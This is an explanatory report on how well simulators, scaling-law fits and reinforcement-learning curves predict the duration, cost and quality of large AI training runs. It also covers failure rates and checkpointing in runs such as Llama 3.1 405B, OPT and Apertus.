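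A simulator can predict the total time of a training step accurately and still get parts of it wrong. Dong and colleagues also checked vTrain's estimate of non-overlapped communication, the transfer time that does not coincide with computation. The error was 136 per cent on a scale that runs to 200, equivalent to an estimate about five times too high. The absolute error averaged 8.7 seconds, although whole steps in the six-configuration test took about 11 seconds and vTrain's totals were off by only 0.2 seconds.

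Dong and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to overlap. vTrain's communication estimate treats transfers as if they happened one after another, but in the real runs many took place during computation. In the 11-second example above, vTrain would report 5 seconds of non-overlapped communication instead of 1. The total can still be right, because a transfer lengthens the step only if some other operation has to wait for it. Canceling errors are a less likely explanation for the accurate total, since vTrain's computation times were off by only 0.7 seconds on average. The mistake did little harm here, but it could matter on a larger cluster, where transfers take longer and less of that time overlaps with computation.

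An error in estimating one part of a training step can also be harmless if that part takes little time. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the estimates for two kinds of transfer were about 50 per cent too low, but the predicted step time was only 9 per cent too low because those transfers took less than 5 per cent of the step.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on models of up to 20 billion parameters, using up to 128 chips. The average error was 4.98 per cent on Perlmutter, an A100 supercomputer, and 9.38 per cent on Vista, which has newer GH200 chips. These errors are relative to the fastest measured step, but the length of a run depends on the average step. On Perlmutter the two differed by less than 1 per cent. On Vista, where each server has one GPU and almost all traffic crosses the network, the average step was between 5 and 108 per cent longer than the fastest. In the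 worst case, the method predicted about 5.9 seconds, the fastest step took 6.4 and the average step took 13.3, so a forecast based on that prediction would have been less than half the run's true length. Zhang and colleagues call their low predictions for Vista conservative, but underestimating is the riskier mistake for someone reserving chips.

Bang and colleagues found larger errors in their own tests of vTrain than LM-SimBench reported. The error averaged 8.37 per cent over 1,440 configurations on eight A100s, and 14.73 per cent over 116 measurements on a cluster of 512. One cause is that transfers took about 30 per cent longer during real training than when measured in isolation. The table shows six of the larger tests, with an established configuration and the one vTrain selected for each model.

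| Parameters and chips | Configuration | Predicted step, seconds | Measured step, seconds | Prediction too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 billion, 64 A100s | Established | 2.92 | 3.94 | 26% |
| 3.6 billion, 64 A100s | vTrain's choice | 2.75 | 3.57 | 23% |
| 18.4 billion, 256 A100s | Established | 7.53 | 9.93 | 24% |
| 18.4 billion, 256 A100s | vTrain's choice | 7.26 | 9.60 | 24% |
| 39.1 billion, 512 A100s | Established | 13.86 | 14.76 | 6% |
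| 39.1 billion, 512 A100s | vTrain's choice | 12.23 | 13.88 | 12% |

All six predictions were too low, but the configuration selected with vTrain was 3 to 9 per cent faster each time. A simulator that underestimates every configuration by a similar proportion can still rank them correctly.

SimAI came closer on larger clusters. Wang and colleagues compared it with real training runs on 128 to 1,024 A100s and H100s, with models including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and found step-time errors below 4 per cent. Training times on Alibaba's clusters fluctuate by up to 5 per cent, so a forecast of any single step could hardly be more accurate.

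### From step time to days

Two lines turn a predicted step time into a calendar:

steps = training tokens ÷ tokens per step

days = steps × step time in seconds ÷ 86,400

Bang and colleagues apply this to Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. Each training step processes 1,920 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 3.9 million tokens, so training on 270 billion tokens takes roughly 68,000 steps. vTrain predicts 42.59 seconds per step for one of the original configurations, which used 2,240 A100s. At that speed, the full run would take 2.9 million seconds, or 33.5 days. It would use 1.8 million GPU-hours and cost $9.0 million at $5 per GPU-hour.

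vTrain also found a configuration with 2,016 chips that would take 35.6 days and cost $8.6 million. The fastest configuration it tried would need 26,880 chips, and their utilisation would average only 17 per cent.

vTrain predicts 33.5 days, but its record suggests the run would take longer. If it underestimated this step by as much as it did the six in the table, the run would take 36 to 45 days. The $0.4 million saving is also much smaller than the likely error in either total, so it is believable only if vTrain ranks the two configurations correctly. The tests in the table don't establish that it does, because they compared configurations with the same number of chips.

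### Clusters of frontier size

Most of this evidence comes from models and clusters far smaller than those at the frontier. The LM-SimBench comparison of vTrain and Calculon used only eight chips and a model small enough to fit on a phone. Two other tests were larger. *Charon* reports errors below 3.74 per cent on clusters of up to nearly 10,000 GPUs. *Accelerating Design Space Exploration for LLM Training Systems with Multi-experiment Parallel Simulation* (2025), which presents the Multiverse simulator, reports results that differ by less than 3 per cent from real training on up to 54,000 GPUs. Both figures come from the simulators' own developers. Meta also simulates clusters of real-world size, but *Enabling AI Network Cross-Layer Design and Operations with Arcadia* (2026) describes a tool for studying the performance of a whole cluster, not of individual jobs.

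Prediction error grows with scale for some simulators and shrinks for others. vTrain's average error was higher on 512 chips than on eight, and Zhang and colleagues' method was less accurate for its largest model than for its smallest. SimAI became more accurate as models grew, because training larger models involves larger messages, which it simulates better. The difference is probably due to how each tool represents the network. A frontier developer with a detailed network simulator and measurements from its own chips can plausibly predict step time to within a few per cent, but an outsider who has only the chips' specifications should expect a much larger error.

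Some parts of a project are harder to simulate at any scale. SimAI assumes that a mixture-of-experts model sends the same number of tokens to each expert, but in a real run some experts receive more and their chips take longer. Simulators also rely on every pretraining step having the same operations in an order fixed in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model writes answers of unpredictable length, so the time per step varies.

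Even a perfect step-time forecast omits the time lost to breakdowns and restarts. Wang and colleagues leave the simulation of faults to future work. For the Swiss model Apertus, stoppages and other overheads added an estimated 29 days to a 61-day run, while a 4 per cent error in step time would have changed the run's length by only about two and a half days.

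## Small runs that predict what a large run will deliver

A training run can finish on schedule and within budget and still produce a model no better than the last one. Developers therefore forecast the model's quality as well as the run's duration before they commit the money. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the planned run.

Forecasters usually use small runs to predict a large run's pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10 per cent would have a loss of 2.30, and one that always gave it 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69.

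### Fitting and extending the curve

The usual formula relates the loss L to the training compute C:

L = c + a × C^b

The constant c is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The exponent b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The formula assumes the developer divides compute sensibly between model size and data in every run.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and first trains three pilot models, with these invented results:

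| Run | Compute, FLOP | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 10¹⁹ | 2.70 | 1.00 |
| Pilot | 10²⁰ | 2.40 | 0.70 |
| Pilot | 10²¹ | 2.19 | 0.49 |
| Planned run (forecast) | 10²⁴ | 1.87 | 0.17 |

The loss falls by 0.30 and then by 0.21, so each tenfold increase in compute brings an improvement 70 per cent as large as the one before. If that pattern continues indefinitely, the remaining improvements add up to 0.49, and the loss approaches a floor of 2.19 − 0.49 = 1.70. Three more tenfold increases would leave the loss 0.49 × 0.7³ = 0.17 above the floor, for a forecast of 1.87. The three pilots together use about 0.1 per cent of the planned run's compute.

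The forecast is very sensitive to small errors in the pilots. If the third pilot had a loss of 2.20 instead of 2.19, the same arithmetic would give a floor of 1.80 and a forecast of 1.92. The original curve reaches 1.92 with about a fifth of the compute. The floor makes up most of the loss at this scale, so a 1 per cent error in the forecast is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about a factor of two.

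Developers can reduce the risk by running more pilots. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes checking the fit by repeating pilots with different random starting points and by leaving out some sizes to see whether the curve predicts them. Uncertainty about the exponent still affects the forecast more as the planned run gets larger relative to the pilots, and having to estimate the floor adds further uncertainty.

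Leaving out the floor is worse. In the example, a curve without one predicts a loss of 1.59, which is lower than the floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports the same mistake with real models, where the curve without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low at 12 billion parameters. On a word-prediction test, including the floor cut the average error from 22 per cent to 6 per cent for one set of models and to 10 per cent for another.

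### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Tuning settings by trial and error was impractical for a model that large, so OpenAI developed training methods that behaved predictably across model sizes. It then fitted the formula above to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the large run began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, without using any results from the run itself. For a run like DeepSeek-V3's, 1/10,000 of the compute would be about 270 GPU-hours, or less than a day on a dozen chips.

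GPT-4's final loss fell very close to the curve fitted to smaller runs. OpenAI shows this in a chart but gives no numerical error, and it did not disclose the model's size or compute. The forecast is impressive because it extrapolated so far, but it is a single success that OpenAI published after it knew the result.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short Python programs, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a similar curve to the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that work). The method works only on problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the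 easiest group.

On another test, called Hindsight Neglect, the trend in smaller models did not predict GPT-4's result. Scores had fallen as model size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

### How well loss forecasts hold

Later tests mostly support extrapolating loss to moderately larger runs. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* reanalyses the training runs behind DeepMind's 2022 work on model size and data. Curves fitted to 221 runs with models of up to 4 billion parameters predicted the loss of 23 runs with larger models with an average error of 0.8 or 1.3 per cent, depending on the formula. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports an average error of 0.15 per cent and a maximum of 0.96 per cent in tests that included new mixtures of training data and models of up to 7 billion parameters, larger than any used in the fit.

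Very small pilots give worse forecasts. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a curve to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicts the loss of models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error is about 8 per cent, which the paper presents as a successful transfer. In the worked example, an error of 8 per cent would be 0.15, nearly the whole gap between the planned run's forecast loss and the floor. The test was hard, though, because some runs repeated the same data up to 64 times.

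*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that a survey by Margaret Li and colleagues found published scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), the standard formula predicted too high a loss even for models with about 1.1 billion parameters, the largest tested.

Public tests also use far less compute than frontier training runs. *Skaling* (2026) includes some of the larger tests, with models of up to 25 billion parameters trained on up to 453 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, each run used at most 7 × 10²² FLOP, about a fiftieth of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Frontier developers can test their curves on much larger models but seldom publish the results.

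Developers also use these curves to choose between recipes, which requires less accuracy because an error that affects both recipes' curves equally cancels out. Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models to evaluate the pretraining recipe for Muse Spark, its April 2026 model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the new recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick, the company's previous model, to reach the same capabilities.

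### From loss to benchmark scores

Customers pay for a model that can do their work, and a lower loss does not translate directly into a higher score on a given task, partly because benchmarks often give no credit for a partly correct answer. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the task 11 per cent of the time. Raising per-step accuracy to 90 per cent raises the score to 35 per cent. Small models may score close to zero on such a task for a long time, which leaves no trend to fit a curve to.

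Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of scaling. Scores on only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to predict or showed no trend.

The choice of test text can even change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, RedPajama and C4, using a question-answering test called CoQA. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher when loss was measured on text from C4, but lower when it was measured on computer code. Small changes in the benchmark matter too. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a smooth curve in one research project but moved up and down in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed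 in other details.

Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from training compute rather than from loss, and finds that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a regular curve. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* finds that models with the same loss perform about equally well on its benchmarks, regardless of how often they repeated their data. These findings are compatible with Lourie and colleagues' if the relationship is stable within one family of models and one set of tests but doesn't hold when either changes. In that case, a developer would have to check each benchmark it cares about with its own pilot runs.

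*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) compares two ways of predicting accuracy on 66 tasks. A standard S-shaped curve had an average error of 3.56 per cent, while a small neural network trained on the records of open models had an average error of 1.99 per cent. Because the network also uses scores from earlier in the run it is predicting, it is better suited to deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one.

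### Why reinforcement learning uses chips poorly

A loss forecast covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs a separate forecast of quality, and its duration is harder to calculate because it takes many more GPU-hours than one would expect from its FLOP count.

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process all the tokens of a passage at once. In reinforcement learning, the model must generate answers before it can learn from them, one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory but does very little arithmetic with them. Generating many answers at once lets the chip do more arithmetic per read, but each unfinished answer also takes up memory.

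Answers also differ in length. In the simplest set-up, the parameters cannot change until every answer in the batch is complete. If most answers end after 4,000 tokens and one continues to 14,000, the chips that finish early are idle for about 70 per cent of the writing time.

The standard set-up in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 80 GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, with 64 writing answers and 16 updating the model. Each update used 768 answers, 16 for each of 48 mathematics problems, and each answer could be about 14,000 tokens long. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. If the model learned once from each answer, writing accounted for a quarter of the arithmetic but took up 80 per cent of the chips, so each chip that wrote answers did about a twelfth as much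 arithmetic per hour as one that updated the model.

Khatri and colleagues reduced the waiting in two ways. They interrupted overlong reasoning with an instruction to give the final answer, and they let the chips that write answers keep working while the others updated the model. Some answers therefore came from a slightly outdated version of the model, so the team limited the lag to eight updates. Writing and updating at the same time led to about the same final performance with less compute.

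Published measurements of utilisation in reinforcement learning are scarce. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes an MFU of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix, which shows how uncertain the figure is. With an MFU of 25 per cent in pretraining and 10 per cent in reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning would take 2.5 times as many GPU-hours for the same number of FLOP.

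The effect on a schedule depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer plans. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, equal to 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. But they note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1.

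### Forecasting a reinforcement-learning run

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying whether developers can predict the gains from reinforcement learning. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems with answers that software can check. Every 100 updates, they tested the model on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They described the share of correct answers, R, with a curve that levels off:

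R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start and A is the ceiling. C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B was 1.7 for the largest run, so doubling the compute from C_mid takes the model from 50 to 76 per cent of its possible gain, and doubling it again takes the model to 91 per cent.

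In that run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, which would take 52 days on 80 chips. The team fitted the curve to results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the second half. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the score levelled off near 0.65. The power law common in pretraining did much worse, giving a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, when fitted to the same results. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, the team fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 in the ceiling.

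These forecasts reach only two to three times as far as the data behind them, whereas OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 covered a factor of at least 10,000. They also extend the same run rather than predict a large model from small ones, so a developer would have to spend between a third and half of the budget before getting a forecast. The curves are more useful for comparing training methods early. For example, small batches performed better at first, but larger ones reached a higher ceiling.

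In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two formulas on a 14-billion-parameter model: the levelling curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They fitted both to the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, nearly twice the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 updates, so early results did not show which formula would be right. Later, a model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. Tests on problems similar to the training data could not have revealed this weakness.

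Meta reports straight-line gains of this kind for Muse Spark as the number of updates increases, and smooth improvement on tasks outside the training data. It does not report how accurately it had predicted either result.

Pretraining loss may help developers forecast the results of reinforcement learning before it begins. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that models with lower pretraining loss score higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that models pretrained on more tokens improve faster. If this holds at frontier scale, a developer could use small pretraining runs to predict a large model's loss, then use that loss to estimate its performance after reinforcement learning, although the errors of the two forecasts would add up.

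### What small runs miss

A forecast from a fitted curve assumes that the large run will work, but the fault that forced Hugging Face to restart SmolLM3 had not appeared in any of its smaller experiments. Reinforcement learning carries a similar risk. Khatri and colleagues' first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10 per cent of answers were being cut off for length. A trial that ended at 3,000 GPU-hours would not have shown the instability.

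The curve also describes only the recipe that produced it. New data or a different training method can change its slope or its floor, so a developer that improves the recipe after the pilots has to rerun some of them. An outsider who extends a company's past results cannot see such changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates, from losses published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have missed this acceleration.

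Finally, pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns later. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki concedes this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

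A model with a lower pretraining loss can still score worse. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. A developer choosing between the two by forecast pretraining loss would have picked the weaker model, even if the forecast were perfect.

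## What large runs have actually taken

Records of finished runs show how much time breakdowns add to the duration predicted by a formula or simulator, which assumes that nothing breaks. The best-documented run on more than 10,000 chips is still that of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released openly in July 2024. Meta published the run's compute, training speed, GPU-hours and number of failures.

### Llama 3.1 405B against the formula

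Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, all active for every token, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The run used up to 16,384 H100s. With all 16,384 running, each sustained about 400 trillion FLOP per second, which Meta reports as an MFU of 41 per cent. MFU was 43 per cent on 8,192 chips and 38 per cent during the long-document phase.

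At 400 trillion FLOP per second, one chip does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run should have taken 26.4 million GPU-hours. Meta's total, given on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* catalogue page, is 30.84 million.

| | GPU-hours, million | Days on 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, from the formula | 26.4 | 67 |
| Ideal, with 10% of the time lost to stoppages | 29.3 | 75 |
| Reported by Meta | 30.84 | 78 |

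The reported figure is 17 per cent above the ideal one. Stoppages explain at most 2.9 million of the 4.4 million extra hours, because Meta reports an effective training time of more than 90 per cent. (Effective training time is the share of elapsed time that went into useful training.)

Long documents probably explain much of the rest. Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens while lengthening the passages in six stages, from 8,192 tokens to about 131,000. The 6ND rule leaves out attention, which at the final length takes about as much computation as everything else in a model this wide. If all 800 billion tokens had come in passages of that length, attention would have added 1.4 million GPU-hours. Meta's total may also include post-training. Meta published only that total, so this breakdown is a reconstruction.

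This run also took longer than its GPU-hours and full chip count would suggest. Epoch AI lists it at 89 days, and 30.84 million GPU-hours over 89 days is an average of about 14,400 chips. That is consistent with a run that used fewer chips for part of the time. Dividing the reported hours by the full 16,384 chips gives 78 days, about 11 days too short.

### What stopped the run

Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of pretraining, an average of one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 47 were planned, for firmware upgrades or changes to settings and data. The other 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours.

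Meta attributes about 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions, errors in the GPUs' main memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. By Meta's counts, GPU faults of all kinds make up 64 per cent of the total. Meta's text gives 58.7 per cent because it lists the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1 per cent of the 419 unexpected interruptions, when they are 35.3 per cent.

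Each parameter update needs results from every chip, so one failure can stop the whole job and leave thousands of working chips idle. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days.

Some faults slow a run without stopping it. A single slow chip can hold back thousands of others, and Meta built tools to find such chips. Training speed also fell by 1 to 2 per cent in the middle of the day, when higher temperatures made the GPUs reduce their clock speed. *TrainMover* (2024) cites measurements in which competing background tasks and network problems slowed training by about 35 per cent on average. These slowdowns lower MFU but do not change effective training time, so a planner who looked only at stoppages would miss them.

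### OPT, two years earlier

Meta had lost a far larger share of its time on OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model it trained on 992 A100s and released in 2022. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* speeds of up to 147 trillion FLOP per second per chip. At that speed, the run's 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP would have taken about 34 days.

Meta also published the engineers' 114-page logbook. The run lasted 63 calendar days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, although one of the team's leaders has put its length at 56 days. In *OPT 175B*, Lockwood estimates from these figures that the job was running for only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

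Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team took more than 100 servers out of use. In a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the servers, removed the bad ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the training state. The team also lost time when the loss shot up, because it had to return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with smaller adjustments to the parameters. Counts of hardware faults don't include that time.

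Epoch AI's list gives OPT's training time as 33 days. That is close to the ideal duration and far below the calendar time, so a published run length can leave out stoppages entirely.

### Why failures grow with the cluster

Suppose one chip fails on average once every *m* hours, and chips fail independently of each other. Then *n* chips together have *n* ÷ *m* failures an hour, and the mean time between failures for the whole job is

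M = m ÷ n

Doubling the number of chips halves the time between failures. Meta's cluster averaged three hours between unexpected interruptions. If Meta used all 16,384 chips throughout the 54 days, that is one interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours. At that rate, a single chip, with its share of the server, network and software faults, would run for nearly six years between interruptions.

Records from clusters of very different sizes roughly fit this rule. The table converts each record into failures per thousand server-days, counting every eight chips as one server. If the rule held exactly and all hardware were equally reliable, the last column would be constant.

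| Run or cluster | Chips | Recorded failures | Failures per 1,000 server-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 3–6 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | At least 105 restarts in two months | about 14 |
| Meta's general research cluster | 16,000 | Eleven months of jobs | 6.5 |
| Meta's vision research cluster | 8,000 | Eleven months of jobs | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 3.8 |

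The first row comes from *BLOOM* (2022), the report on an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. Llama's training run used 43 times as many chips as BLOOM's, but the failure rate per server was about the same. However, BLOOM's rate includes only GPU failures, while Llama's includes every unexpected stop.

The rates for the two research clusters come from *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 4 million jobs at Meta. The mean time to failure fell in proportion to the number of chips, most consistently from 32 chips upwards. The paper projects 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 A100s and 14 minutes for one on 131,072. These projections use the general cluster's average failure rate, which implies about 29 hours for 1,024 chips, but jobs of that size failed every 7.9 hours. Scaling from that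 measurement would give half an hour at 16,384 chips. The projected 1.8 hours seems nearer the truth, given Llama's 3.1 hours between failures.

Failures are not fully independent because the same faulty hardware can cause several of them, which gives operators some control. Kokolis and colleagues looked for servers that kept failing despite passing the usual checks, and found 24 on the general cluster, 1.2 per cent of the total. Finding such servers on both clusters cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more chips from 14 per cent to 4 per cent. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 B200s, also finds that a small group of servers accounted for a disproportionate share of removals. Nvidia trained its 56-billion-parameter model on 6,144 H100s, using a service that identifies the faulty part and keeps it out of the next attempt. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that this made the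 time between failures 3.3 times as long.

The failure rate also changes over time. On Meta's general cluster, it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per thousand server-days within a year, as successive driver bugs and batches of bad network links caused problems. A planner who measured the rate in a good month could underestimate later failures by a factor of seven.

### How often to save

After a failure, the job restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats everything since. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but each one can pause training. Let δ be the length of the pause, τ the time between checkpoints and M the mean time between failures. Pauses take up a share δ ÷ τ of the run. A failure strikes on average halfway between two checkpoints and so costs τ ÷ 2 of repeated work, once every M hours. The total share lost is about

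δ ÷ τ + τ ÷ 2M

Lengthening τ shrinks the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

τ = √(2 × δ × M)

This result is known as the Young–Daly formula. At the best interval, the share lost is √(2δ ÷ M).

For Llama, M was 3.1 hours, or about 11,100 seconds. Meta reports checkpoints of up to 4 gigabytes per chip and a sustained storage speed of 2 terabytes per second, so saving a checkpoint from all 16,384 chips would take at most 33 seconds. The table gives the interval between checkpoints for a 33-second pause, for a shorter one, and for the five-minute pause that Kokolis and colleagues assume for their clusters.

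| Pause for each checkpoint | Best interval | Time lost to pauses and repeated work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 3% |
| 33 seconds | 14 minutes | 8% |
| 5 minutes | 43 minutes | 23% |

An effective training time above 90 per cent means that all losses together took less than 130 of the 1,296 hours. If each checkpoint paused training for 33 seconds, saving checkpoints and repeating lost work would take 100 of those hours, leaving under four minutes for each of the 466 restarts. With a 5-second pause, each restart could take nearly 12 minutes. Meta's checkpoints therefore probably stopped the chips for much less than 33 seconds.

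Developers achieve this by copying the model's state quickly and writing it to storage while training continues. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team behind Apertus, the Swiss 70-billion-parameter model, did this. The team used the Young–Daly formula to set the interval between checkpoints at 250 updates, which is about 24 minutes at the speed and batch size of its scaling tests on 4,096 chips.

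The exact interval between saves matters little. Saving half as often as the formula recommends raises the loss by only a quarter, from 8 to 10 per cent in the 33-second case. Shortening the pause or the restart helps more than fine-tuning the interval.

### Effective training time on large clusters

Restarts take time even when no work is lost. *FFTrainer* (2025) lists the delays. The standard communication software waits ten minutes by default before it treats a silent chip as failed. The chips must then set up their connections again, which took 1,000 seconds on 2,048 GPUs in one case, and load hundreds of gigabytes each. With R for the length of a restart, the formula that Kokolis and colleagues use for a long, high-priority job becomes

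effective share = (1 − (R + τ ÷ 2) ÷ M) ÷ (1 + δ ÷ τ)

A planner divides the ideal duration by this share. *MoFa* (2025) describes a performance model for pretraining that similarly adds start-up, recovery and checkpoint time to the predicted duration. The model leaves out time spent waiting for chips, which can be substantial on a shared machine. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes such waits in training a family of open models from Barcelona. The team at first had to resubmit its job by hand after every error, and once other users had joined the cluster, each new job waited until enough servers were free.

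Kokolis and colleagues estimated an effective share of about 0.9 for Meta's research jobs on 2,048 to 4,096 chips. They could not measure unproductive time directly, so they assumed five minutes for each checkpoint and each restart. With the same assumptions and the general cluster's failure rate, the formula gives 0.74 for 12,000 chips. Raising that to 0.9 would require either cutting checkpoint time to about ten seconds or reducing the failure rate from 6.5 to about 1 per thousand server-days.

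Meta reported more than 90 per cent effective training time for Llama on up to 16,384 chips, so that level is achievable in practice. This remains the main public measurement above 10,000 chips. The 2026 study of 504 B200s still relies on Meta's 2024 count of interruptions for its evidence about large clusters. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that ByteDance had over 100 failures in several weeks on 12,288 chips, but the number of failures is weak evidence of how much time was lost.

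Larger clusters must recover from failures faster to spend the same share of their time training. At Llama's failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every 30 minutes. Ten-minute restarts would take up about a third of the time, and two-minute restarts about 7 per cent. Developers that train at this scale must have shortened their restarts, made their hardware more reliable or found ways to keep training while they replace a failed chip, but they have published little about which of these they did.

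### Runs disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Some developers of open models publish enough detail to compare the chips, chip-hours and days their training runs took. Their figures cover different things, so comparing them also requires the last column of the table, which shows what each figure includes.

| Model | Chips | GPU-hours | Days | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters (2025) | 384 H100s | 276,480 | 30 | The main run, without the failed first attempt |
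| Apertus, 70 billion (2025) | 4,096 GH200s | about 6 million | about 90 | Hours leave out failures and downtime; days are an estimate with overheads |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion (2025) | 1,024 H100s, 512 at first | 1.38 million, from the cost | about 56 | Everything from the start of pretraining to the final evaluation |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | up to 512 A100s | about 235,000 | about 23 | The main pretraining phase |

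Olmo 3 allows the closest check on the formula. The 32-billion-parameter model's main pretraining phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens. At the reported MFU of 41 per cent, measured against a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the 6ND rule gives about 720,000 GPU-hours. Ettinger and colleagues report that the phase took 9.5 days on 512 chips and 35 days on 1,024, including crashes and slow periods, which comes to about 980,000 GPU-hours. That is 35 per cent more than the estimate, though part of the excess is attention computation, which the 6ND rule leaves out.

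The gap is wider for Apertus. At the tuned software's speed of 723 tokens per second per chip, the run would take 59 days. The 90-day estimate is about 50% longer, even though it assumes that the machine is already set up for the job.

Much of the work was setting up Alps, the Swiss supercomputer, which had mainly been used for scientific simulation. Coles and colleagues describe a Linux fault that frequently crashed servers during long jobs. Developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest Linux version approved for Alps still contained it. A fault in Nvidia's compiler was hard to reproduce in tests, but jobs on large numbers of chips were almost certain to fail at start-up because of it. Other users' jobs slowed the shared storage, and training speed became steady only after the team moved its data to faster disks. A trial on a few servers would have revealed few of these problems.

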